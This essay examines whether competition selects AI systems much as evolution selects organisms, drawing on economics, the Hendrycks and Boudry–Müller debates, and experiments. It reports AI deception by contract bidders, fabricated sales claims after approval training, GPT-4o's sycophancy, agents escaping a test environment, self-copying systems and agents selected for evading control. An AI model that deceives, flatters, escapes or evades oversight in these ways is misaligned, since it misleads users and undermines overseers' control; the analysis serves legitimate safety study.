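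*Persona Parasitology* works out what Lopez's comparison predicts if it is taken seriously. In terms of the parasite's condition, F is very small for a persona, because spreading takes only the effort of pasting a text into a new chat. The persona also doesn't have to take money from anyone, since it runs on a chat service that other customers and investors already support. Its weak point is T, because a user may get bored or be talked out of the relationship, and the developer can retrain or retire the model, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o despite a campaign to keep it.

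Loyal users are a weaker exception to claim (b) than they seem. Someone who subscribes to keep talking to a persona is paying for something they value, which makes them a customer even if others think the money is wasted. A user on a free plan pays nothing, so the persona depends on the provider continuing to offer free chats. When the model behind the persona disappears, a loyal user can take the seed to another chatbot, but someone still has to pay for the inference there.

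## Is competition among AI systems a form of natural selection?

Claim (c) is that demand shapes which AI systems last and which of their traits persist. Economists long ago made a similar claim about firms and worked out many of the conditions it requires.

### Selection among firms

In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950), the American economist Armen Alchian asked how anyone could predict what firms do when no manager knows which policy will earn the most. He answered that profitable firms stay in business and loss-making firms close, whatever their managers knew or intended. Alchian imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads picked at random, when only one road has petrol stations. Someone who knows where the petrol stations are can predict which road will still have cars travelling on it later.

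In this account, a firm only needs a positive profit to survive. A mediocre firm survives if its rivals are no better, so the survivors' policies may be far from the best possible. Managers also copy the habits of successful firms, often without knowing which habit caused the success.

Milton Friedman went further in *The Methodology of Positive Economics* (1953), arguing that economists may treat firms as if they maximised their returns, because a firm that doesn't tends to lose resources and can continue only if outsiders supply more. That exception applies to much of the AI industry. Investors were still covering OpenAI's losses in late 2026, for example.

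Selection also needs some continuity in what firms do. If a firm grew last year because of a lucky decision that it won't repeat, its growth doesn't make such decisions more common. Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter addressed this in *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982) by focusing on routines, a firm's settled ways of hiring, setting prices or choosing research projects. Staff keep following them, so the firm inherits them from its past. In Nelson and Winter's models, a profitable firm invests and its routines come to govern more of the industry, while a firm with poor profits looks for new routines or copies a rival's. An AI developer's routines would include how it collects training data and which tests a model must pass before release, and these routines can outlast any model made with them.

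Even then, the better-informed don't always win. In *If You're So Smart, Why Aren't You Rich?* (2006), Lawrence Blume and David Easley studied traders who bet on future events. When traders can bet on every possible event and the economy's total resources stay within fixed limits, a trader's long-run fate depends on

ln β − I

where β is the weight the trader gives to next year's spending compared with this year's, and I measures how far the trader's beliefs are from the true probabilities. Traders with the highest value survive, and everyone else's share of the wealth shrinks towards zero. If all are equally patient, accurate beliefs win. But suppose an event has a 50% chance each year. An informed trader with a β of 0.95 scores −0.051. A trader who puts the chance at 60% has an I of 0.020, but with a β of 0.98 still scores −0.041, and so drives the informed trader out by saving more. When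 traders can't bet on every event, the misinformed can win even without being more patient.

By analogy, an AI product whose backers can afford to wait longer may outlast a better one. Firms, unlike mutations, can also change the rules they compete under. A failing firm can lobby the government for subsidies or tariffs, as the Adam Smith Institute's *Genes, Guesses and Going Concerns* points out.

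### Lewontin's three conditions

Biologists have a general test for natural selection, which the geneticist Richard Lewontin set out in *The Units of Selection* (1970). Individuals must vary, offspring must tend to inherit the differences, and some variants must leave more offspring than others. The test doesn't require genes, so it can apply to firms or software.

Small differences in how fast AI systems spread compound quickly. Suppose two systems start with equal use, and one grows 20% a month while the other stays level. After ten months the first has grown by a factor of 1.2^10, or about 6.2, and has 86% of all use (6.2/7.2). If the second had grown 10% a month, the first would have about 70%.

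The system that stayed level has lost share but no users, and it keeps running as long as those users cover its costs. It shrinks only if the two systems compete for something limited. If they divided a fixed 100 machines in proportion to use, the growing system would go from 50 machines to 86 and the other from 50 to 14.

Inheritance determines how much of this change remains once successors replace both systems. Suppose the faster-growing system is the more flattering one, so that flattery's share of use has risen from 50% to 86%. If successors fully inherit their predecessors' manner, flattery's share starts the next generation at 86%. It starts at 68% if half the change carries over, and at 50% if none does.

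Model weights meet the inheritance condition easily, because a copied file is identical to the original. For the same reason, the copies don't vary when a developer runs one set of weights on 10,000 machines. Variation comes from fine-tuning and merging. In the family trees on Hugging Face, models resemble their parents and some have far more descendants than others, but the trees don't show that any particular inherited trait caused the difference.

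Agents vary in their instructions, tools and notes, and a copy inherits even what the original has recorded while running, unlike a puppy, which doesn't inherit the tricks its parents learned. Researchers can breed agents' instructions deliberately, as *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) does. On the open internet, the doubtful condition for natural selection is unequal propagation. Some agents are copied more than others, but their owners decide nearly all of the copying, and no published case shows an agent paying for descendants out of its earnings.

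Product lines such as ChatGPT and Claude loosely meet all three conditions for natural selection. They differ, each release reuses data, code and methods from earlier ones, and their market shares change. But the market has only a few large product lines, so one company's lawsuit or chip shortage can easily outweigh any effect of its product's traits on market share. Designers can also drop a trait on purpose or take one from a rival.

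Meeting the conditions therefore settles rather little. They leave open how strong selection is, which traits it spreads and who does the selecting.

### From competition to selfishness

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety uses Lewontin's conditions for natural selection to argue that the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish. In his account, companies and armed forces adopt AI agents to avoid falling behind rivals that do, and they hand over more decisions as the agents prove reliable. After months without having to correct the agents, they begin to see checking the agents' work as a waste of money.

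Different users give their agents different goals and limits, which provides variation. Developers base new agents on old ones or imitate agents that do well, which provides inheritance. Even a model trained from scratch reuses earlier designs and data. Some agents then spread faster than others.

Hendrycks compares an agent instructed never to break the law with one instructed not to get caught breaking it. The second has all the first one's options and some extra ones, so it should generally do better in competition. He expects similar advantages for agents that appear more useful than they are, gain influence, or are hard to switch off. A firm is more likely to keep an agent that its daily operations depend on than one it can easily remove. Once agents design their successors, people lose influence over the next generation, and generations can follow each other so quickly that these traits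 soon build up.

Selfishness here means behaviour that helps an agent's information spread, often at others' expense, whatever the agent's motives. Hendrycks says an AI that automates a task and leaves someone jobless is often selfish in this sense. A combine harvester would also count as selfish by this definition, because it replaced farm workers. AI could therefore spread by replacing workers without tending to deceive its owners or resist being switched off, which are the traits that make his conclusion alarming.

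How the two agents compare also depends on the chance of getting caught. If an illegal shortcut earns $1,000 and the fine is $20,000, the shortcut pays only if the chance of a fine is below 5%. Hendrycks allows for this, since his less scrupulous agent weighs fines against profits. But an owner who can't check that calculation may prefer an agent that never takes the shortcut. The case of GPT-4o gives some support to his point about switching off, since its admirers delayed its removal from ChatGPT, though they couldn't prevent it.

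Hendrycks cites the history of AI as evidence that competition erodes safety. People could inspect the rules of Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997. Models that learn from data replaced such programs because they performed better, but their workings are much harder to follow. In this case, competition did lead developers to give up a useful safety property. It is uncertain whether they will give up other safety properties too, because customers may be more willing to pay for reliability than for transparency.

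Natural selection could explain how AI systems would come to seek survival and resources, which gives Hendrycks's argument an advantage over a more familiar one. The familiar argument is that an AI system will seek both because they help with almost any goal, but *Instrumental succession* objects that nobody has identified a clear mechanism by which such drives would arise.

### The domestication objection

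Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, accept that AI systems could evolve selfish drives if they went feral, but deny that market competition is enough to produce such drives. They compare AI development to animal breeding. Wolves and dogs both evolved, but people decided which dogs would breed and often chose the obedient ones. Similarly, AI companies, customers and regulators mostly choose systems that are helpful and obedient.

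Their argument draws on the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who holds that evolutionary processes can be more or less Darwinian. The more that agents with foresight direct such a process, the less it resembles the blind evolution that produced predators and parasites. Selection by itself implies only that traits that help a variant get copied will become more common. If getting copied depends on pleasing a person, obedience may be one of those traits.

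However, breeders don't always get the traits they have in mind. Charles Darwin distinguished methodical selection, in which people breed towards a goal, from unconscious selection, which happens without one. According to *The concepts of “domestication” and “artificial selection”*, he found that unconscious selection had played a fundamental role in the history of domestication. For example, wild wheat drops its grain when ripe, so early farmers gathered more grain from plants that held on to it, and then sowed what they had gathered. Over many generations, wheat came to hold its grain, though nobody had planned it. People can likewise control which AI systems get copied without controlling which traits spread.

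Domestication can also reverse. *Getting Back to Nature* reviews cases of domesticated animals and plants that returned to living without human care, even though domestication can leave a species less able to thrive in the wild.

### The exchange of 2026

*Evolvable AI*, an April 2026 paper by evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and AI researcher Luc Steels, distinguishes two scenarios. In the breeder scenario, people set the selection criteria and control reproduction. In the ecosystem scenario, selection arises in an open environment and human control weakens. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry think AI is moving towards the ecosystem scenario.

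Tierra, a program that the ecologist Thomas Ray wrote around 1990, is a small ecosystem of this kind. Ray put a program of 80 instructions into a computer's memory, where it copied itself with occasional errors. The copies competed for memory and processing time. Soon there were programs of only 45 instructions that had lost the code for copying and used a neighbour's instead. These parasites spread because their small size made them quick to copy, although nobody had designed or chosen them.

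Müller and his co-authors argue against the comparison with dogs and cattle on the grounds that farmers bred animals for traits, such as more milk, that had no effect on the farmers' control over them. Developers select AI for cognitive ability, which could help a system escape control. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a summary from the team's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, adds that any imperfect attempt to control reproduction favours variants that can evade it, much as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. AI could also evolve faster than bacteria. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* explains that a model might work out which functions it needs to survive, then find code that provides them, without waiting for a lucky mutation.

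Müller and his co-authors see systems such as the Darwin Gödel Machine as edging closer to an ecosystem. The machine picks a coding agent from its archive, uses a language model to write a modified version and tests the result. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry disputes how close current methods come to an ecosystem. He replies that people wrote the machine's coding tests, and that performance on those tests largely determines which agents have offspring.

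The two sides also disagree about what follows when thousands of people copy and modify open-weight models. Müller and his co-authors think this looks more like ecology than husbandry. Boudry answers that thousands of separate breeders also produced the different dog breeds, and that their varied tastes made it less likely that all dogs would end up alike. He is right that having many breeders is different from having none. But some of the people selecting AI systems are criminals. Boudry replies that any harm would then come from human intentions, but that doesn't reduce the harm.

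Grant Ramsey and Juncheng Tao state their view in the title of their paper, *Selfishness Is Not the Reason Evolutionary AI Is Dangerous*. Fraud offers one reason to agree with them. If fraudsters keep modifying and sharing a model because it gets past banks' checks, each version may be more harmful than the last, whether or not it can be called "selfish".

In July, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argued in *Reply to Boudry* that even breeding can go wrong, because developers will have to judge complex systems by their behaviour and may miss rare failures. A simple calculation supports this concern. If a system fails catastrophically once in 100,000 tasks, a trial of 10,000 tasks has a 90% chance of missing the failure, but ten million tasks in everyday use would produce about 100 failures. They also cited experiments in which AI systems copied themselves, sometimes by exploiting weaknesses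 in other computers. They acknowledged that this ability had not evolved, but said it would allow a transition to the ecosystem scenario.

In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry concedes that developers will probably have to select systems they don't understand, and that this carries some risk. He notes that breeders did the same for thousands of years. He rejects the appeal to precaution by Müller and his co-authors, because giving up a useful technology can also do harm, though he endorses their proposal to ban the release of self-replicating agents. He grants that some AI will plausibly go feral one day and be very hard to stamp out, but he expects a long contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software rather than a catastrophe. Müller and his co-authors accept that keeping the kind of control breeders have would make catastrophe less likely.

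Boudry's case is weak on deception. In *What Does AI Want?* he argues that a model in use has no stake in deceiving anyone, because its future copying doesn't depend on whether the deception works. But in his earlier essay he wrote that deception seems to harm a model's prospects, since developers retrain deceptive models and select against the trait in later releases. If they do, a version whose deception goes unnoticed has better prospects than one whose deception they catch. Müller and his co-authors describe the same effect with antibiotics. Boudry could still reply that anything like an animal's drive to survive would take thousands of generations to produce, and developers have released far fewer.

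A reader of *What Does AI Want?* worried about a more recent attack, in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face. The attack is good evidence that agents can get access to machines nobody meant them to use. It would be evidence of evolution only if copies of the agents had kept running afterwards and passed on the traits that helped them do so.

### An observation that would separate the two sides

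Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose a practical check on whether a system could evolve. An assessor would ask whether the system can start new copies by itself, whether changes to its prompts, memories or code persist, how new variants arise, why some variants do better than others, and what access the system has to things like browsers and cloud accounts. They also want developers of high-impact agents to record each agent's lineage. Researchers could then see which variants leave the most descendants.

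Researchers could then test the domestication view. Suppose a developer finds that its model misleads users in 10% of test cases and trains successive versions to mislead them less often. Independent researchers try each version on similar cases that the developer has never seen. If domestication works as Boudry expects, the rate should fall together on both sets of cases. If control is selecting for evasion, the rate might fall to 1% on the developer's own test but stay near 10% on the unseen cases.

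One such gap could mean only that training had taught the model too narrow a lesson. To show selection, the gap would have to persist over several generations, and the lineage records would have to show that versions with undetected faults left more successors because of those faults. The sign of a true ecosystem, a growing number of running copies that no person had started or chosen to support, would be easier to interpret.

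### Buyers, training and self-copying

Much of the disagreement is about who or what does the selecting, which affects which traits spread. Buyers choose among finished products based only on what they notice, such as price, speed and manner. The person who signs the contract may never use the product, so a trait that annoys the staff can survive if it appeals to the purchasing department.

Training works on a much finer scale. The developer's software adjusts the weights in many small steps, each meant to improve a score. Most of the intermediate versions never become separate products. Training can therefore reinforce a trick for passing coding tests without solving the problem, even though no customer would want it, or remove a trait customers would love if the score doesn't reward it.

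A self-copying system can spread without pleasing buyers or scoring well on tests, provided it can get machines to run on. Small size helps, as it did in Tierra, and so do low running costs and the ability to avoid removal. Usefulness helps only if it brings in resources.

More than one of these kinds of selection may act on the same trait in turn. Suppose a model's readiness to admit uncertainty makes developers 20% more likely to release a version but makes customers 30% less likely to keep using it. The combined effect is 1.2 × 0.7 = 0.84, so the trait becomes less common even though developers prefer it. If customers were only 10% less likely to keep using it, the combined effect would be 1.2 × 0.9 = 1.08, and the trait would spread.

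An agent that sold its services and spent the profits on copies of itself would undergo selection both by buyers and by self-copying. The economists Jeffrey Ely and Balázs Szentes model a related possibility, in which machines help to produce more machines. As long as the agent's income came from willing customers, they would still influence which copies it could afford, but they would judge only the service they bought. If an agent served them well and also evaded its owner's attempts to switch it off, both traits could help it spread.

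## Which traits spread when AI systems compete for payment or approval?

Experimenters can study competition by building a small market, choosing what it pays for and seeing which AI systems do well. In some experiments, altered copies of successful agents replace unsuccessful ones, which is selection within a population. In others, researchers update a model's weights to favour whatever won, or let an agent rewrite its own instructions after seeing how it did. Population selection is closest to what Lewontin described, but demand can shape an AI system's traits in all three ways.

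### A market for arithmetic

In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Charlie Pilgrim and three colleagues set up populations of 20 agents that answered arithmetic questions for pay. A typical question was 60,494 × 65,125 − 15,306 × 43,936. All the agents used the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, with its reasoning mode switched off, so any working had to appear in the output. They differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions given to the model before each question.

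Each agent started with 1,000 units of an imaginary currency and received 100 for every answer, right or wrong. One market fined agents 500 for each wrong answer but didn't charge for tokens. The other charged one unit per output token but had no fines. An agent left the population when its balance fell below zero. To replace it, the researchers picked one of the top five survivors by profit per round, had the model rewrite that survivor's prompt "with variation", and gave the new prompt and 1,000 units to a new agent. Neither the agents nor the model that rewrote the prompts had access to the market's payment rules, and the agents had no memory of earlier rounds, so none of them could plan around the rules.

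The researchers also ran a neutral version without payments or charges. In each round, two randomly chosen agents left, and their replacements got rewritten prompts from randomly chosen parents. The researchers ran each version ten times, for 25 rounds each time.

| Version | Accuracy, first to last round | Tokens per answer, first to last round | Founding agents with descendants at the end | Largest family's share of the final population |
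|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine for errors | 37% → 94% | 312 → 443 | 5.1 of 20 | 47% |
| Charge for tokens | 37% → 10% | 309 → 160 | 1.3 of 20 | 93% |
| Neutral | 38% → 67% | 310 → 383 | 6.7 of 20 | 32% |

The fine produced agents that were nearly always right, which is the clearest experimental case of competition spreading a trait that customers would want. When agents were charged for tokens instead, they became nearly always wrong, although no rule rewarded wrong answers. The model multiplies large numbers by writing out the steps, so an agent that writes less makes more mistakes. Across all 1,751 agents, accuracy and token use had a correlation of 0.82, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. Biologists call traits correlated when selection for one also changes the other.

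The evolved prompts show how this happened. Late prompts in the market with fines told agents to work step by step and double-check their calculations. In the market that charged for tokens, one late prompt began "You are a silent calculator" and another included "Silence is mandatory".

In the neutral version, accuracy rose by 29 points without selection, perhaps because a model asked to vary a short prompt tends to add advice about working carefully. With only ten runs the rise could be chance, but it suggests that selection doesn't account for the whole climb to 94%. Compared with the neutral version's final round, accuracy was 27 points higher with the fine and 57 points lower with the charge for tokens. Pilgrim and colleagues attribute both differences to selection, along with the fall in token use. They don't attribute the rise in token use to selection, because 443 tokens was not reliably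 different from the neutral version's 383.

Selection was strongest in the market that charged for tokens. In eight of its ten runs, every agent in the final round descended from the same founder. The neutral version also replaced two agents per round, but none of its runs ended with a single family, so fast turnover can't explain the result.

### Doing better than the others without breaking even

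The payment rules also determine whether an agent can support itself. If a is the share of questions it gets right, an agent in the market with fines can expect to gain

100 − 500(1 − a) = 500a − 400

units per round, so it breaks even at 80% accuracy. At the starting accuracy of 37%, it loses 215 units per round and would typically run out of money in the fifth round. At 94% it gains 70.

In the market that charged for tokens, an agent gained 100 units per round minus one for each token it wrote, so it broke even at 100 tokens. The average agent wrote 309 tokens in the first round, losing 209 units, and 160 in the last round, losing 60. A new agent that wrote 160 tokens every round would go bankrupt in its 17th round.

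An agent can do better than the rest of the population and still fail to cover its own costs. The silent calculators succeeded because their rivals lost money faster. The population stayed at 20 only because each replacement arrived with 1,000 units. At about two replacements per round, this added nearly 2,000 units per round, as much as all 20 agents together received for their answers, so the experimenters were heavily subsidizing the population. Without replacements, it would have shrunk until only agents that wrote 100 tokens or fewer were left, if there were any. Some agents may already have been below 100, since 160 is an average, and more rounds might have lowered the average further.

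The same thing could happen among real companies if investors keep funding whichever firm has the smallest losses. Traits could spread between firms for years before anyone found out whether a firm with those traits can cover its costs. So demand can shape traits, as in claim (c), even when claim (b) fails and the systems don't cover their costs.

The silent agents were also inefficient at producing correct answers. On the averages in the table, agents in the market that charged for tokens used about 835 tokens per correct answer at the start and 1,600 at the end. The agents that evolved under fines used about 470.

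Pilgrim and colleagues didn't test a market that both fined errors and charged for tokens, but their averages suggest what might happen in one. A careful agent would pay 443 units for tokens and expect 30 in fines, for a total of 473. A silent one would pay 160 for tokens and expect 450 in fines, for a total of 610. The careful agent would win, and it would keep winning as long as the fine was above about 337 units. If the buyer checked only some of the answers, it would have to check about two-thirds of them for a 500-unit fine to have that effect. (An agent somewhere between the two might beat both.)

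Buyers can easily check arithmetic, but legal advice and market research are harder to check, and a buyer may never learn that an answer was wrong. Pilgrim and colleagues expect the most damage in fields where buyers can't or don't check the work. Their experiment used one model, one kind of task and agents that never interacted with each other, so it shows that such selection can happen but not how common it is.

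### Agents told to survive

The agents in the arithmetic market had no idea that they could go bankrupt. Hansen, Tonini and colleagues (2026), in *The Energy Society*, did the opposite and told their agents that survival was their primary motivation. Five agents, each running a different small open-weight model, had to live on a budget of energy for 30 rounds. Generating text used up energy according to

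C = 0.015 · T · √S

where T is the number of tokens and S is the model's size in billions of weights. A thousand tokens cost 30 units on a model with 4 billion weights and 45 on one with 9 billion.

Agents earned energy by answering exam questions worth 200, 500 or 800 units, depending on difficulty. Agents that answered the same question correctly split the reward. In each round, agents first recommended actions to one another, then each chose to attempt a question, give energy away or do nothing. An agent that ran out of energy shut down, and only a gift of energy from another agent could restart it.

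In the competitive version, each agent's goal was to maximise its own energy. The three smallest models kept going for all 30 rounds in all five runs, earning between 1.13 and 1.42 units for every unit they spent. The two larger models shut down in every run, one after an average of 14 active rounds and the other after 5.

The larger models failed partly because they wrote more. When the researchers charged every model the same price per token, the largest still spent 153 units per round, while the three smallest spent between 55 and 71. But none of the agents shut down in that version, probably because the change also cut everyone's price per token by at least half.

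In the cooperative version, the goal was to maximise the group's total energy, and the agents gave each other energy, which they had never done in the competitive version. The agent running Google's Gemma4-E4B used 29% of its turns to give energy away. Nearly all gifts went to the two largest models, which lasted longer as a result, averaging 19 and 10 active rounds, but still earned less than half the energy they used. The Gemma agent shut down in two of the five runs. Amazon similarly used profits from its other businesses to keep Alexa going, though it could afford to do so.

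The agents rarely tried to harm each other directly. In one variant, an agent could spend 10 units to make a question worthless to everyone, but this used up its turn. Only one agent did so, four times. But agents in the competitive version more often recommended the same question to several rivals, which would have made those rivals split the reward.

An agent that saves energy after being told to survive may simply be following instructions, whereas the arithmetic agents came to use fewer tokens without being told to save money. Hansen and colleagues gave the survival instruction in every version of their experiment, so finding out how their agents would behave without it would require running the same economy with that sentence removed. The instruction didn't fully control behaviour, since a shared goal was enough to make some agents give away energy they needed to stay active.

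No agent in this study had descendants, so traits could not spread through the population. The results show which models last under one pricing rule. They may not apply to commercial models, which are far larger than any of these five and can often charge more for their work.

### Training a model to win approval

Commercial models change mostly through training. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open-weight models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, to win over an audience. The models wrote sales pitches from real descriptions of electronics, campaign statements from real biographies of election candidates, or social media posts from real news articles. El and Zou instructed them to stay truthful.

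For each item, the model wrote two versions. GPT-4o mini played 20 audience members with different personalities, who each chose a version and explained why. El and Zou then trained the model on the version that most of the audience chose. In a second method, called text feedback, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments. After training, the model wrote messages about 1,024 new items, and GPT-4o checked them for several kinds of fault.

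The table shows the results for text feedback. A win rate of 50% would mean the audience liked the trained model no better than the original.

| Setting | Fault | Qwen: win rate | Qwen: messages with the fault | Llama: win rate | Llama: messages with the fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Misrepresentation | 50.5% | 0.9% → 1.3% | 55.9% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Elections | Disinformation | 53.0% | 5.7% → 7.2% | 54.9% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
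| Elections | Populist rhetoric | 53.0% | 26.7% → 29.9% | 54.9% | 23.0% → 25.0% |
| Social media | Disinformation | 57.5% | 1.7% → 4.8% | 52.4% | 7.8% → 5.5% |
| Social media | Encouraging unsafe behaviour | 57.5% | 1.6% → 1.9% | 52.4% | 1.0% → 1.4% |

Faults became more common in nine of the ten comparisons. In one example, the original model's pitch for a watch case didn't mention the material, while the trained model's pitch called it silicone, which wasn't in the product description. In the tenth comparison, Llama's disinformation on social media fell by more than a quarter even as the audience came to like its posts better.

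The paper's headline figures are relative increases, so they look more dramatic than the numbers in the table. Disinformation in Qwen's social media posts rose by 188.6%, from about 17 posts to 49, which is a large change even in absolute terms. But the 40% rise in Qwen's misrepresentation came from about four more faulty pitches out of 1,024. The abstract also pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14% rise in misrepresentation, though the two figures come from different training methods.

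El and Zou repeated the experiment with audience members described only by age, sex, education, income and where they lived. Misrepresentation and populist rhetoric again rose, by 18% and 19% on average. Election disinformation showed no average change and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly, so the harm depended partly on who was judging.

Real people also preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches, choosing them over pitches it wrote before this training in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), almost exactly the rate in the simulation. Like the simulated audience, they judged the pitch without receiving the product. A customer whose watch case turned out not to be silicone could return it and leave a bad review. El and Zou acknowledge that real users might punish fabrications in this way, and that training on their feedback might do less harm.

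### Bidders that rewrite their own instructions

An agent's behaviour can also change while its weights stay the same. In *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026), agents revise their instructions after competing for contracts. In one of the 50 scenarios, a client needs an online shop for at most $5,000 within 14 days. Neither bidder can truthfully promise this, because one can build it for $3,500 but needs 21 days, and the other needs only 10 days but can't charge less than $6,500.

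GPT-4o played the client, who chose a winner based only on what the bidders said. It also played an auditor, who compared the bidders' claims with their true abilities. After one session, an agent reviewed what had happened and rewrote its instructions once.

Agents won far more often and deceived more after the rewrite. Among agents with permission to deceive, Qwen3-Max's win rate rose from 12% to 56%, and the share of its turns containing a falsehood rose from 70% to 82%. Among agents whose instructions didn't mention deception, GPT-5's win rate rose from 6% to 48%, and its share of deceptive turns rose from 64% to 78%.

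These results don't support the paper's claim that deception emerged spontaneously. Agents had already said something false in 84% to 98% of sessions before they rewrote anything, so the rewrite only strengthened an existing habit. The size of the improvement is also doubtful. The client was told to name one of the two bidders as the winner, yet no pairing of the two sides' reported win rates before the rewrite adds up to more than 20%. Ying and colleagues don't explain what happened to the other wins.

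They also call deception an "evolutionarily stable strategy", which in biology means a strategy that no rare alternative can displace once most of a population follows it. Testing this would require following a population of mostly deceptive bidders and a few honest ones over many generations, rather than observing a single rewrite by a single agent.

Ying and colleagues asked other agents to win by being the best option and warned them that getting caught in a lie would ruin their reputation. These agents also did well. In a smaller test with ten scenarios, Gemini 2.5 Pro won every contract under this advice, with falsehoods in about 40% of its turns, compared with 82% when it had no advice about honesty. But it made more false claims per session than without the advice, because each deceptive turn contained more of them. The advice also worked less well for some agents in unfamiliar scenarios,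 where Qwen3-Max won 67% of contracts after advice to be honest and all of them after advice to deceive.

Lying went unpunished in this market because the client never found out whether the winner delivered, and the warning about reputation was never enforced. This was equivalent to never collecting the fine in the arithmetic market.

### When honesty and cooperation pay

Real sellers usually want more than one contract, so a reputation for honesty can be worth money. In *The Value of Reputation on eBay* (2006), Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues had an established postcard dealer sell matched sets of cards under his own name and under new names with little history. Buyers paid about 8% more when he used his own name.

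Suppose the same 8% premium applied to the $5,000 contract for the online shop, so that a good reputation earned the bidder an extra $400 per job. If a lie would bring in an extra $1,500 once but cost the bidder the premium from then on, a bidder that expected at least four more jobs would earn more by telling the truth. An agent that planned to disappear after one job would earn more by lying. An AI agent can easily take a new name, but it would lose the premium under that name too, so the premium discourages changing names as long as buyers distrust newcomers.

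Selection may also favour cooperation. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024), Vallinder and Hughes had agents play a game in which one agent could give up some of its resources and another would receive twice that amount. All the agents end up with more if they all give, but each keeps more for itself by giving nothing. The more successful half of each generation survived, and new agents drew on the survivors' advice when choosing a strategy. Over ten generations, cooperation rose among agents running Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did not reliably rise with Gemini 1.5 and fell with GPT-4o.

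The rules were the same for all three models, so the outcome depended heavily on what kind of agents entered the competition. However, Pilgrim and colleagues note that the study had no control in which survivors were picked at random. Passing advice from one generation to the next might itself have changed the agents' behaviour.

### The flattering update

In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o trained partly on its users' approval. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that ChatGPT users give its answers. OpenAI believes that this reward and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) in check.

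The update did well in OpenAI's automated evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and decided to trust the users. It finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it had seen enough of the update's behaviour to change the model's instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) says the rollback followed widespread reports of the model supporting even delusions and destructive ideas.

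Users therefore seem to have approved of the update at first and then turned against it. Timing may partly explain this. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. A user can give a thumbs-up within seconds, long before acting on the advice. Praise for a business plan may also feel deserved until the user sees that ChatGPT has praised other people's plans just as warmly.

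OpenAI corrected the problem within days, which is evidence that harmful traits don't always last even when they win approval. But its account doesn't mention cancelled subscriptions or lost sales, so it can't show that the market would have removed the trait without a decision by the company. OpenAI also changed how it chooses future models by adding tests for sycophancy and committing to block a release over problems with a model's behaviour, even when trial users like the model.

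The protests over GPT-4o's removal that August showed that many users still wanted a warm manner. An experiment published later that year suggests that flattery is hard to get rid of because users prefer it. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Cheng, Lee and colleagues had people discuss personal conflicts with AI models. Those who got flattering answers became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the answers higher and were more willing to use the model again.

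### Do customers pay for reliability and safety?

People can approve of an AI system without spending anything, so their willingness to pay is a better guide to which systems will attract resources. König, Wurster and Siewert measured this in *Consumers Are Willing to Pay a Price for Explainable, but Not for Green AI* (2022) by asking more than 1,000 people in Germany to choose between imaginary AI assistants that differed in price and other features. People valued an assistant that could explain itself, but a small increase in price cancelled out that advantage. They hardly cared how much energy it used. These choices were hypothetical and made before ChatGPT existed, and people who have since relied on a chatbot's wrong answer may feel differently.

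Customers pay much more for models that work better, as OpenRouter's users did when they chose Claude 3.7 Sonnet over far cheaper models. They were probably paying partly for reliability, since a coding model that makes fewer mistakes saves its user time. But usage figures can't show how much reliability mattered compared with speed, style or the ability to do harder tasks.

How much a firm will pay for a model should depend on what an error costs it. Suppose a cheap model charges 2 cents per task and gets 95% of tasks right, while a better one charges 10 cents and gets 99% right. If each error costs the firm $5 to fix, the total cost per task, including errors, is 27 cents for the cheap model and 15 cents for the better one. If each error costs only $1, the totals are 7 cents and 11 cents. The better model costs less overall whenever an error costs more than $2. A bank and a maker of party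 games could therefore sensibly choose different models, and both models could stay in use.

This calculation works only for errors that the buyer notices and pays for. In a trial of 100 tasks, the cheap model would be expected to make five errors and the better model one, but the buyer can count only the errors they recognise. Independent test results can help a buyer who can't recognise errors, if the tests resemble the buyer's own work.

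Safety features often protect people other than the buyer. If a campaign's chatbot writes a false but popular post, the campaign gains votes and the misled voters are harmed. El and Zou note that organisations using AI in this way may pay for the damage only if a court finds them liable. Some safety features protect the buyer, such as safeguards that stop an agent from deleting a company's files or leaking its customers' data, and firms have good reason to pay for those. But a buyer who pays extra to protect strangers has higher costs than a rival who doesn't, and may get nothing in return unless a regulator, an insurer or an important client insists on that protection.

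## How do governments and large buyers affect which AI systems survive?

A regulator or an important client can insist on a feature that ordinary customers wouldn't pay for. Whether the developer complies depends on what it would lose by refusing. *The External Control of Organizations* (Pfeffer and Salancik, 1978) gives a general account of this, now called resource dependence theory. Organisations need things they can't produce themselves, such as money, materials and permission to operate, so they tend to respond to whoever controls those things.

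### When a developer has to comply

According to AcaWiki's summary of the book *The external control of organizations*, the main influences on how dependent one organisation is on another are the importance of the resource, how few others control it, and how freely its owner can decide who gets it. Importance includes the share of the total that one party supplies and how long the organisation could manage without the resource.

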